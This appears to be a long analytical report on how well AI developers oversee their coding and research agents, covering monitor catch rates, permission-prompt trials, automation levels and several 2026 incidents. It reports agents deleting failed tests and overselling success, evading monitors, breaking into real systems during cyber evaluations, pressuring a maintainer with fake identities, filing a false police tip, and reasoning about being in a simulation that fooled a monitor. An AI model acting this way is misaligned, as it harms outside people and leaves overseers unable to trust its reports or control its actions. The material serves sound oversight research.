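Whether one or two flags per thousand is a lot depends on how often agents misbehave. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study from the AI research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 5,000 came from the public dataset SWE-chat, and the rest came from Transluce's own use of agents.

The study looked for *monitor evasion*, in which an agent weakens monitoring or review without the user's permission, and *overselling success*, in which it makes misleading claims about its work. One agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert to a new format, then said it had converted the tests. The pipeline agent did something similar. The study counted a case as severe if the misbehaviour was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent or had serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed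 code into a live product.

| Severe behaviour | SWE-chat sessions | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Overselling success | 1.8% | 0.1% |

Transluce's headline figure of around 2% for each behaviour therefore applies only to the public dataset. In Transluce's own sessions, of which there were about 3,700, the rate of monitor evasion rounds to zero, so there was at most one severe case. The rates in these two sets of coding sessions differ so much that neither is a reliable guide to what Anthropic's agents do.

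A language model judged the sessions using written criteria for each behaviour. Claude Fable drafted the criteria from a plain description and annotated examples, and the researchers reviewed them and made changes where necessary. They were especially careful to avoid false positives among the severe cases, which may have made the measured rates too low. Zhang also warns against using the study to compare models, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of tasks.

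If severe monitor evasion were as common in Anthropic's 50 to 100 million weekly transcripts as it is in SWE-chat, one to two million of them would contain it, ten to twenty times as many as the offline monitor flags for any reason. If severe overselling were as common as it is in Transluce's own sessions, there would be 50,000 to 100,000 cases a week, no more than the total number of transcripts the monitor flags.

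But a session isn't the same unit as a transcript. SWE-chat sessions may be much longer than Anthropic's transcripts, which average only a few decisions each. If one session corresponded to 15 transcripts, and the misconduct appeared in only one of them, a rate of 1.9% per session would be about 0.13% per transcript, which is within the monitor's flag rate of 0.1% to 0.2%. Anthropic's monitor may also be designed to detect other things, and it may not count overselling as suspicious. The Transluce results therefore don't show that Anthropic flags too little, though serious misconduct can be common enough in ordinary coding work to produce many times more cases than a queue of 50 can hold.

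### Testing the whole chain

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) studied how companies test their offline monitoring in *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*. As far as GovAI knows, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published anything about theirs. Both use *synthetic attacks*, which are invented transcripts containing the kind of harmful action a misaligned model might take. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these attacks, but not how many get past the later filters and reach a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees flagged independently, but this is weak evidence that the monitor works well if employees notice only the obvious cases.

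GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of model outputs they monitor, the share of synthetic attacks that the pipeline sends to a person, and the share of those that the person escalates as a real concern. Multiplied together, they give a rough catch rate for the whole chain:

share caught = share monitored × share sent to a person × share escalated

Suppose a company runs 200 synthetic attacks through its pipeline. The monitor flags 180, later filters pass 60 of those to people, and the reviewers recognise 45 as attacks. The company can truthfully publish a flag rate of 90%, but the full pipeline caught only 22.5%. If the monitor covers only a quarter of ordinary traffic, the pipeline catches under 6% of similar attacks in real work.

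GovAI also wants companies to report how long it takes to detect an attack, and to make the synthetic attacks resemble real ones. The second request is hard to satisfy because nobody has a good collection of real attacks by a misaligned model. A company could start with its own incidents, such as the sub-agent that deleted other people's jobs, then write variants that are harder to notice and publish results for the two sets separately.

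A team that reads 50 cases a week can't take on many extra ones without dropping real work. Adding five synthetic attacks a week would spread a test of 200 over 40 weeks. It would also make the test fairer, because the reviewers wouldn't know when they were being tested. Park says that to check Anthropic's oversight figures, outsiders would need, among other things, a published catch rate for known misbehaviour and independent attempts to defeat the monitors.

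### How well users check Claude Code

Some of the best data on human review comes from Claude Code's permission prompts. When Anthropic described auto mode in March 2026, users were accepting 93% of the prompts. By August, Anthropic put the figure at 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because if one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them. Users' settings are better evidence of how carefully people review commands. As of June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

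Anthropic's August announcement also describes a direct test. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

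The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also says how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the rest:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

If a tester and the classifier had both checked every command, with either able to stop it, they would have caught 943, only six more than the classifier caught alone. The testers stopped 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. This suggests that the commands the classifier missed were also harder for people to recognise, though the evidence is only six cases.

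The testers also became less attentive over a session. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default, and the design may have favoured the classifier. The testers had no project of their own to protect, which may have made them less careful than usual. The announcement also omits how often the testers refused safe commands. But these weaknesses seem unlikely to explain a gap of 75 percentage points.

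Anthropic found a similar pattern in real use. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June that its safety pipeline had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those under auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the trial because it covers only flagged sessions, and people who approved commands by hand may have been doing different work.

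### From approving to interrupting

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, Anthropic found that experienced Claude Code users tend to stop reviewing each action and intervene only when needed. The Decoder reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rises to over 40% after about 750 sessions. Interruptions also rise, from about 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn is the agent's work between two messages from the user.

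Anthropic acknowledges in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* that part of the change may reflect users adjusting the product to preferences they already had, rather than increased trust. Users who wanted fewer prompts had to change the default settings.

One person can supervise one agent well by interrupting it when it goes wrong. The user can let it read files undisturbed and step in when it starts editing the wrong one. But the user has to notice the mistake, and agents are running for longer. Among the longest sessions, the time that Claude Code worked before stopping nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. On Anthropic's research platform, the monitors have to detect problems, and a person who reads a flagged transcript days later can no longer interrupt the run.

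### What carries over to trained reviewers

The 13.6% catch rate doesn't apply to the researchers who read Anthropic's high-priority cases, because the testers were in the middle of another task and had no particular reason to expect a dangerous command. The researchers know that an automated system flagged each case as suspicious, and with 50 cases a week they have time to read the surrounding steps. Claude Code users also seem to pay more attention to larger decisions, since they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the rejected plans were probably unwanted rather than dangerous, but users were evidently reading them.

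The loss of attention is more likely to carry over. Fifty cases a week is a light load for a team, but if the same people had to read 500, most of them false alarms, the work would start to resemble clicking through prompts. Expertise may not prevent this, since Anthropic's staff dismissed correct warnings about training environments.

The overlap between what people miss and what machines miss matters even more in offline review. In the trial, people saw the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, and they caught six. A reviewer who reads only flagged transcripts never sees what the monitor missed, and can only separate real cases from false alarms. GovAI's third figure, the share of synthetic attacks that reviewers escalate, doesn't show how well they recognize false alarms. A reviewer who escalated everything would score 100%, so a company would also need to publish how often its reviewers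 escalate harmless transcripts.

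## Comparing oversight with the share of work AI does

Whether reading 50 cases a week is enough human review depends on how much work Claude does without a person following along. Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI R&D in February 2026, according to 杨, and 26% by August. An engineer who rewrites a data-cleaning program by hand knows if a check for damaged records goes missing, but one who leaves the rewrite to an agent finds out only if the agent mentions it or a monitor flags it. Anthropic therefore depends more on its monitors with each task it hands to an agent.

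### Why Anthropic reports the two together

Anthropic said it was publishing to inform the public. Kaplan stated the underlying worry more directly in December, writing that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight" because so much about alignment is uncertain. In its June report, Anthropic said recursive self-improvement could end with an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. It added that it hadn't reached that point and that doing so wasn't inevitable. According to The Decoder, Anthropic also warned that rare cases of misalignment could compound in this scenario.

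A company that wants to avoid unsupervised self-improvement needs to know both how much of its research AI does and how much of that work anyone supervises. It can't infer one from the other, because AI could lead 80% of the research at a company that supervises it closely, or 10% at a company that barely supervises it.

Chan and colleagues explain in more detail how automation could weaken oversight. Researchers who stop doing hands-on work may lose the detailed knowledge of a codebase needed to spot errors in it. They may also give coding agents instructions without following what the agents do. And if a company decides it needs fewer researchers, it will have fewer people to check the work.

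*Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an article by the campaign group Secure AI Now, adds that agents inside AI companies often have permissions similar to employees'. It cites METR, which knows of no company that strictly requires human oversight of what these agents do. METR's not knowing of one is weak evidence that none exists, though a company with such a rule would have good reason to publicise it.

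### Six levels of automation

Anthropic adapted its automation scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). O\*NET is a database that describes about 1,000 jobs in the US economy and the tasks that make them up. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found its descriptions far too broad for AI research and drew up a list of more than sixty tasks instead. It then rated each from 0 to 5 by how much of the task current AI automates. Anthropic's version of the scale runs from AL0 to AL5. In Epoch AI's original, the levels are:

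| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AL0, not used | Nothing useful | All the work |
| AL1, marginal | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | Work much as before |
| AL2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly drive the work and review everything |
| AL3, collaborates | Large chunks, under close direction | Make the decisions and join the pieces together |
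| AL4, leads | Most of the task, from a high-level request | Supervise, correct and approve |
| AL5, autonomous | The whole task | Little or nothing |

In August, Claude was at AL3 or above in over 90% of Anthropic's AI R&D. Since 26% was at AL4 and none at AL5, close to two-thirds was at AL3. In the typical task, a person still directed Claude closely.

The pipeline repair would be an AL4 task because the engineer made one request and got back a report. If the engineer had chosen which file to change and reviewed each edit, it would have been AL3, and the engineer would have had a good chance of seeing the deleted check.

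So a person still supervises AL4 work, at least on paper. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, sensibly kept the verb in quotation marks, because a reader could easily take the figure to mean that nobody supervises a quarter of the research. But the scale describes how work is divided between the person and the AI, not how well the person supervises. An engineer who reads every changed line and one who skims the report and approves it are both working at AL4. It would be rash to treat them as equivalent, given that testers in the trial approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown.

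The same problem affects the top of the scale. When a person supervises only by reflex, the task is effectively AL5, but the records still show that person's approval, so the rater may well choose AL4. The absence of AL5 work therefore reflects both Claude's abilities and who was nominally in charge.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) provides some outside evidence on AI agents' abilities. It describes InnovationEval, in which recent frontier models try to discover a new machine learning technique on their own. The target is the improvement that human researchers achieved in a paper the models hadn't seen. The agents' best efforts reached 15% of that improvement, even though they had thousands of dollars' worth of computing for their experiments. This fits with a score of zero at AL5, but it is an early result based on a single technique. Inventing a training method is also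 much harder than most day-to-day work, and an agent can complete a task autonomously by doing something as simple as restarting a crashed job overnight with nobody watching.

### How Claude rated the tasks

According to press accounts, Anthropic sampled weeks of its staff's work and collected about 15,000 tasks in 542 categories. Claude then rated how automated the work was.

The sampled tasks all came from staff members' weeks, which may explain why none reached AL5. A person had at least some connection with every task. If one agent notices a fault and starts a second agent to fix it, and neither tells a person, the work may not appear in anyone's week. Epoch AI acknowledges a related weakness in its own task list. The list is based on how people do research now, so it will miss any progress AI systems make by routes that don't resemble human work.

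The sample is large enough that sampling error matters little. If the 15,000 tasks were independent, the margin of error on the 26% figure would be less than one percentage point. The true margin is somewhat wider because tasks from the same person's week tend to be similar.

The ratings are a bigger source of error. Claude's rating matched a staff member's exactly 59% of the time and was within one level 97% of the time. Two staff members' ratings matched exactly only 35% of the time.

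It looks odd that Claude agrees with people more often than they agree with each other, but there is an innocent explanation. If people's ratings scatter around a typical answer, and Claude usually gives the typical answer, Claude will match more of them than another scattered rater would. This can't account for the whole difference, though. Suppose staff members rate the same tasks independently, with 59% of their ratings at Claude's level and another 38% one level away. Even if that 38% splits evenly between the level above and the level below, which produces the least agreement, two staff members should match about 42% of the time:

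0.59² + 0.38² / 2 ≈ 0.42

The reported 35% is lower. The two comparisons may have used different tasks or people, or so few ratings that the difference is due to chance. Another company copying the method should find out why the results differ before relying on the 59%.

Rating a task one level too high or too low matters most at the border between AL3 and AL4, because so much of the work is at AL3. If a tenth of the AL3 tasks belonged at AL4, the AI-led share would be about 32%. If a quarter of the AL4 tasks belonged at AL3, it would be just under 20%. Mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel, so the error in the total is probably smaller than the error in individual ratings. Random error would have to be implausibly large to produce a rise from under 1% to 26%. A change in the version of Claude doing the rating, or in its instructions, could have contributed, so the same version should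 rate both months with the same instructions.

Staff ratings aren't a firm standard to judge Claude by, either. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, cites METR's own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers from such surveys. Since Claude is grading its own share of the work, Park says outsiders would need a third party or another company's model to test Claude's grading. They would also need a method that companies share.

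Even an accurate share could be a poor guide to how fast research is moving. METR objected that Anthropic's argument in the Risk Report overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration well before full automation. By November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had estimated that the company was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace, though nothing was at AL5. Chan and colleagues also describe the opposite case, in which AI does nearly all the research but one human activity, such as setting its overall direction, holds everything up. Automating that activity could speed up progress dramatically but barely change the share.

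### Oversight needed and oversight achieved

In their March paper, Chan and colleagues define oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. *Oversight demand* is how much of this the research needs. The *oversight gap* is the part of that demand that goes unmet:

oversight gap = oversight demand − oversight achieved

The term *oversight capacity* refers to the ability to provide oversight, including expertise, staff time and monitoring tools. Capacity isn't in the formula because a company can have it and not use it, to save money or through negligence. In the pipeline case, demand for oversight is high because the program feeds a model's training data. The company has the capacity to meet that demand if an engineer who knows the cleaning program is available, but no oversight takes place unless that engineer or a working monitor examines the edit.

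Automation can increase the demand for oversight. Agents work faster than people and produce more experiments, code and decisions that need checking. They may also make more mistakes, because of limited ability, poisoned training data or a learned tendency to game their rewards. If progress speeds up, each decision has larger consequences, since the next model may be a bigger jump than the last.

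Automation can narrow the gap too. Agents leave logs and written reasoning, which makes their work easier to audit than a person's. A company can also monitor an agent continuously, which would be impractical with employees and unacceptable to them. Claude could write better monitoring tools, and it could give researchers more time for review by taking over routine coding. Chan and colleagues note that researchers might instead spend that time making models more capable, which would raise the demand for oversight again.

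A rising automation share therefore doesn't prove that the gap is widening. It helps to know which tasks have been automated, because some research tasks are themselves oversight. Epoch AI's list, for example, includes monitoring training runs and catching problems as they emerge. When Claude moves from AL3 to AL4 on that task, people hand over some of the supervision as well as the work. Anthropic could publish the automation level for such tasks separately. It probably already has the data in its 542 categories, but they average 28 tasks each, so it would have to combine several to get a reliable figure.

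### What the September figures supply

The March paper proposes fourteen metrics, ten of which relate to oversight. The last column of this table compares them with the main figures in Anthropic's September oversight measurement.

| Proposed metric | What it informs | In the September oversight figures? |
|---|---|---|
| How often oversight systems catch an AI told to subvert research | Capacity | No |
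| Staff views on how much AI helps with oversight | Capacity | No |
| Number of researchers and the spread of their performance | Capacity and oversight achieved | No |
| Time researchers spend on oversight | Oversight achieved | Partly: cases read, but not hours |
| AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Oversight achieved and demand | No |
| Defects in AI-generated work, by level of review | Oversight achieved and demand | No |
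| Attempts by AI to subvert real research | Demand | Partly: blocks and flags, but not confirmed attempts |
| Tests for misaligned behaviour | Demand | No, though developers publish some with new models |
| Lists of what AI may do without approval | Demand | No |
| Performance of AI alone compared with people and AI together | Demand | No |

Anthropic's own figures, such as coverage and review time, aren't among the fourteen. They mostly describe the monitoring tools and how much the company uses them, so they help in assessing capacity and, to some extent, the oversight achieved, but they include very little about demand. The automation share can partly fill that gap, since more AI-led work generally means more to oversee. This is the best reason to read the two measurements together.

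The AI-led share of work is only a rough substitute for oversight demand, because it doesn't show what is at stake. A simple count of tasks gives equal weight to tidying a chart and deciding whether to scale up a training run. Chan and colleagues propose surveying researchers about large decisions, asking whether AI generated the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that people adopted with little change. If Claude's recommendations start to determine which training runs go ahead, oversight demand could jump while the AI-led share stays at 26%.

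Some of the missing metrics should be fairly easy to produce. Chan and colleagues name three metrics as the most feasible starting points for companies that want to track oversight: AI's role in high-stakes decisions, researchers' time and the permission lists. Anthropic already samples staff weeks, so it might be able to estimate review time from the same material. Permission lists mainly require writing down decisions the company has already made.

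Counting defects takes the most work and would be the most informative, because it tracks the gap directly. A company would take random samples of AI-generated code, analyses and training logs, and record what review each had received, any faults, how severe they were and when they were found. Suppose 2% of AI-written code changes turn out to have a serious fault after human review in one quarter, and 4% in the next. If the reviewers are just as thorough as before, the work has become harder to oversee. Chan and colleagues warn that the checks used to find faults may work better on human mistakes than on AI mistakes, so the true rates could be higher. They also rate this metric as fairly sensitive because it could reveal that a company's oversight is poor, which may be one reason companies don't publish it.

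Anthropic found that in the week of 13 to 20 July, safety work used about 6% of the computing power for all AI R&D and about 12% of the computing power for AI-driven R&D. If AI-driven R&D is part of that total, it used at most about half of the computing power, because otherwise its safety work alone would exceed 6% of the total.

The 6% safety share doesn't show how much went to monitoring agents. Safety research may add to oversight capacity by producing better monitors, but a company could double its safety share by running larger experiments on how models work internally while people still read 50 cases a week. Park adds that checking the 6% figure would require publishing the category definitions and rerunning the classification on a random sample.

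### If agent activity grows fourfold

Suppose that Anthropic's agents do four times as much work on the research platform next year, the monitors block and flag at the same rates as in August, and people still read 50 high-priority cases.

| Per week | August 2026 | Fourfold activity |
|---|---|---|
| Actions blocked | About 4,800 | About 19,000 |
| Transcripts flagged | About 100,000 | About 400,000 |
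| High-priority cases people read | About 50 | About 50 |
| Flags per case read | 2,000 | 8,000 |

Coverage would still be 100%, the block rate would still be one in 47,000, and people would still read 50 cases. But the share of the agents' work that people read would be a quarter of what it was in August. Someone who compared only those three figures with August's would wrongly conclude that oversight was unchanged, so a company should publish the totals behind its rates, including the number of transcripts.

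In the earlier hypothetical week, 10,000 transcripts contained real misconduct, and with perfect ranking people could have found 50 of them, or 0.5%. With four times the activity, 40,000 transcripts would contain misconduct, and people could still find only 50, or about 0.1%.

Keeping pace with the growth would not be expensive for a company that runs tens of thousands of agents at once. At an hour per case, reading 200 cases a week would take five full-time reviewers instead of slightly more than one, and would bring the ratio back to one flag in 2,000. Checking every blocked action at two minutes each would take about 16 people. If the company still read only 50 cases a week after such growth, the reason would more likely be its priorities, or a shortage of people with the right expertise, than the cost of salaries.

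An easier way to restore the ratio is to raise the monitor's threshold for flagging transcripts. If it flagged a quarter as many, the total would return to 100,000 flags a week and people would again read one in 2,000, but the monitor would miss more misconduct. Raising the threshold also wouldn't change the share of all transcripts that people read, which would still have fallen from one in 1–2 million to one in 4–8 million.

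The constant rates are a simplification. If most of the extra flags came from the same few causes, the amount people need to read would grow more slowly than activity. It would grow faster than activity if agents moved into unfamiliar work, where they may go wrong in ways that neither the monitors nor the reviewers have seen.

The automation share doesn't show which of these is happening, or even whether activity has grown. If researchers asked each agent to try ten approaches to a problem instead of one, the agents would make about ten times as many decisions, but the work would still count as a single task at AL4.

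### Why subtraction doesn't work

The 100% coverage figure is a share of agent activity on one platform, and the 26% of work led by AI is a share of tasks in sampled weeks of staff work. Because these are shares of different things, the 74-point difference between them is not meaningful and doesn't show that Anthropic has more oversight than it needs.

The units also differ in size, because one task can involve tens or thousands of decisions. Suppose two companies each complete 1,000 research tasks in a month, 260 of them at AL4, so both report that AI leads 26% of the work. At one company, an AL4 task takes 40 decisions, as in the pipeline repair, so the monitors have about 10,000 decisions to check. At the other, the agents run long series of experiments and an AL4 task takes 4,000 decisions, so the monitors have about a million to check.

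The oversight figures also cover only one platform, while the automation figure is based on staff members' weeks, which can include work done anywhere. For example, one employee's unlogged agents deleted other people's jobs on a sensitive cluster. If that week had been in the sample, the task could have counted towards the AI-led share, but the oversight figures would have left it out.

There is also a mismatch in the other direction, because the monitors check agents' decisions at every level of automation, including AL3 work that an engineer is directing closely. The published block rate combines blocks from all these levels, even though a block may be the only thing preventing damage in an unattended AL4 task and may simply repeat what the engineer was about to do in an AL3 task.

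### Counting both by the task

Oversight and AI's share of the work could both be measured by task, from a person's request to the finished result. Anthropic already has automation ratings for about 15,000 tasks. For each one, the company would have to find all its transcripts, including those of sub-agents, and record whether monitors checked the actions and whether a person examined the result before it took effect. If tasks count equally in the 26%, about 3,900 of these tasks are at AL4, which is plenty for a useful estimate.

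The company would also need a standard for how much oversight each task requires, which its permission list could provide. Suppose the rules require a person to check any change to training data before it takes effect, and that this and similar rules apply to 1,000 of the 3,900 AL4 tasks. Suppose also that, according to the records, people checked 800 of them, and that the same sort of check catches 40% of planted faults in a separate test. If each of the 1,000 tasks contained one fault, the checks would catch 320. The other 680 would get through, 200 because nobody checked the task and 480 because the checker didn't notice the fault.

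Unlike the 74 points, this is a gap in Chan and colleagues' sense, because the oversight required and the oversight achieved are in the same unit. It also shows where to spend money, since checking the other 200 tasks would catch another 80 faults, whereas raising the catch rate from 40% to 80% on the 800 already checked would catch another 320.

The result depends heavily on rules that the company itself writes. If the company decided that changes to training data no longer needed a human check, the measured gap would shrink immediately without the agents being any safer. Chan and colleagues face a related problem, which is that people disagree about how much speed and money to give up for oversight, so they look at changes in demand rather than setting an absolute level. A company that reports a gap in tasks should therefore publish any change to its rules and recalculate the previous figure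 under the new ones.

Written rules can also differ from practice, since managers may grant exceptions freely or approve requests without reading them. The count of defects would help because it doesn't depend on the rules. If serious defects become more common in AL4 tasks that the company exempted from human review, the exemption was probably a mistake.

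## Checking the figures against known incidents

Known incidents provide another check on a company's oversight figures that doesn't depend on the company's own rules. When someone discovers that an agent did something it shouldn't have, an assessor can ask whether the agent was on the platform the figures cover, whether a monitor was running, who or what noticed the behavior, and how long that took.

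Tracing how an incident was handled shows where the fault lies. For example, a colleague might notice the damaged records three weeks after the pipeline agent deleted the check. If the agent was working outside the research platform, the published figures were too narrow to include it. If it was on the platform but no monitor read its transcript, the coverage figure was wrong. If a monitor read the transcript and let it pass, the catch rate is too low. If the monitor flagged the transcript on the first night but nobody opened it for three weeks, the monitor worked, and the company needs more reviewers or a better ranking of flagged transcripts.

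These are the answers for the main cases of 2026 that involved Claude models:

| Case | On the research platform? | Monitoring at the time | Who or what noticed | Time until noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in during a security evaluation, January | No | No alarm | Anthropic, while gathering transcripts for METR | Six to eight months |
| Three break-ins during security evaluations, from April | No | Not in real time | Anthropic, in a search of old transcripts | Up to three or four months |
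| False tip to a police website, 18 July | Probably not, as it happened in a test | No alarm | Anthropic | About two months |
| Actions against outsiders in a UK government test, 25–28 July | No | General security monitoring | That monitoring | Up to three days |

### Break-ins during security evaluations

The three cases Anthropic disclosed in July all began as capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and Claude got into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the most serious impact was access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another case, Claude published malicious code in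 a public software registry. Fifteen real systems ran it in the hour or so before the registry's security systems removed it.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, which led Anthropic to search its own transcripts and find these cases. Anthropic began the search on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day, and had identified all three incidents by 24 July. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July, and the two it could reach had noticed nothing.

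The earliest of these incidents went undetected for three or four months, then took about a day to find. The evidence had been in the transcripts all along, but nobody had looked for it. Anthropic says each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so even a monitor that lagged an hour behind the agent could have stopped most of them early.

The July review missed the January case, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The review relied on an agentic search, in which an AI agent does the searching, partly because Anthropic wanted to disclose quickly. Anthropic found the case in August and then widened its search from about 141,000 transcripts to 481 million, so the larger scan confirmed a case that was already known.

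Finding the four known incidents again was only a small test of the scan. A scan that catches only 70% of such incidents would still find all four about a quarter of the time:

0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24

Anthropic also knew what the four incidents looked like when it designed the scan, and all four had occurred in evaluations built by the same outside partner. An incident of another kind might be harder to find. Because the first stage looked for signs of internet access, the scan would have missed an agent that did damage only inside the company's own network.

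### The UK government's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed its case much sooner. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a security exercise with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, took 17 of them, and an OpenAI model took the other two. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm.

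The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. The evaluation team started reading the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour had ended every run and isolated the machines.

The response was quick, but the detection was partly luck. The agent triggered the alert by using the anonymity network to get around a website's restrictions. If it had used an ordinary connection, it might have continued for longer. AISI acknowledges that it had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran, and that in several cases only vigilant outsiders prevented a worse result.

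One agent also left public messages that agents in later runs found and used. A monitor that read each transcript separately could have seen one agent leave the messages and others use them without connecting the two, just as it could miss the link between the pipeline agent's report and its sub-agent's edit.

AISI ran these agents on its own systems, so the case provides no evidence of how well Anthropic's monitors work. But it shows that a developer's internal figures leave out agents that others run with the developer's unreleased or less restricted models. AISI has since done extensive work on its security and monitoring, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). Open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

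### The false tip and other real websites

Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that in the Philadelphia case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Nobody had asked it to attack anything. One page belonged to a police site about unsolved murders, and Claude filled in the form there, saying it might have information about a case. The site's records show that the tip was marked as spam, and it never reached the police.

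Loupia (2026), in *Anthropic coupe l’accès à Internet de ses IA pendant leurs tests*, writes that the tip came to light two months later. The police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after Claude had sent it.

The monitor that Anthropic built for its test environments in August might not have stopped Claude from submitting the false tip. It checks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access, but this task required live web pages, so filling in a form looks like ordinary browsing. To catch the tip, a monitor would have to detect that the form went to homicide investigators and that what Claude wrote was untrue.

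Two days after telling the police, Anthropic reported a wider group of unintended actions on real websites, some run by US federal, state and local agencies. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its web-fetching tool. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the break-ins and their real-world effects minimal. It describes most of them as persistence, meaning Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped.

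These cases came from both evaluations and internal use. An internal case on the research platform would test the September figures directly, because Anthropic reports that it monitored everything there in August. The assessor could ask whether the monitor had flagged the action and, if so, what happened to the flag. The same action on another platform would show that the figures cover too little. Anthropic withholds the names of the organisations involved, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, but it could state the platform and the monitor for each case without revealing whose website was involved.

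### Running old incidents past new monitors

A company can get more out of an incident by replaying its transcript to the monitors it has now. This partly solves the problem of unrealistic test cases, since the misconduct actually happened. Anthropic did this with the three break-ins it had disclosed in July:

| Safeguard | Result on the three break-ins |
|---|---|
| New live blocking monitors | Caught the behaviour reliably |
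| Cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a generally released model | Would have blocked all three |
| Auto mode's classifiers | Would have blocked two |
| New offline monitors that read the model's reasoning | Caught two, missed the one involving Mythos 5 |

The offline monitors' miss is the most informative result because the Mythos 5 transcript is the one that worries Anthropic most. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, and the monitor accepted this and concluded that nothing real was being harmed. An agent's written reasoning usually helps a monitor understand the agent, but it can also mislead the monitor.

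AISI's researchers saw the same behaviour when they recreated their own incident (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers warn that such justifications could make monitoring harder.

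An agent's explanations can mislead people too. In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, largely because Claude had described the internet as simulated in its reasoning. By September Anthropic had concluded that the reasoning was biased and that it shouldn't have relied on Claude's account of its beliefs. A reviewer who reads 50 flagged cases a week, each with the agent's explanation attached, could make the same mistake.

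The successes in the table deserve less weight than the failures. Anthropic built the live monitors with these incidents in mind, so we would expect the monitors to catch them. A fairer test would use incidents that came to light only after the monitors were finished. The false tip and the other website cases could be used, as long as Anthropic hasn't adjusted the monitors since.

### What Anthropic changed in August and October

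The August changes were mainly about security evaluations. Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It built the blocking monitors and moved its riskiest internal cyber tests into more strongly isolated environments. It also ran automated monitors over transcripts of recent internal evaluations. Anthropic says these found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox, and that although models had used various misconfigurations, none of these compromised outside systems.

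Anthropic also gave its outside testers a set of practices, which it says it also follows. By default, a cyber evaluation should have no internet access, and testers should verify this before each one. They should also have the model try to escape beforehand, under close supervision. Prompts should give an instruction such as "You should not access the internet". Anthropic's own prompts had instead made a claim about the environment that turned out to be false. Testers should also check that the exercise has a solution, because agents that can't complete a task often look for a workaround. In AISI's test, some misconfigured prompts led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed within the rules.

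These practices still allowed internet access for cyber evaluations that needed it. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations in October. *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (Europa Press, 2026) says the restriction applies to all internal evaluations, not only those that test hacking, and will last until Anthropic can guarantee control of its agents. The company is also changing its training to make this kind of misbehaviour less likely.

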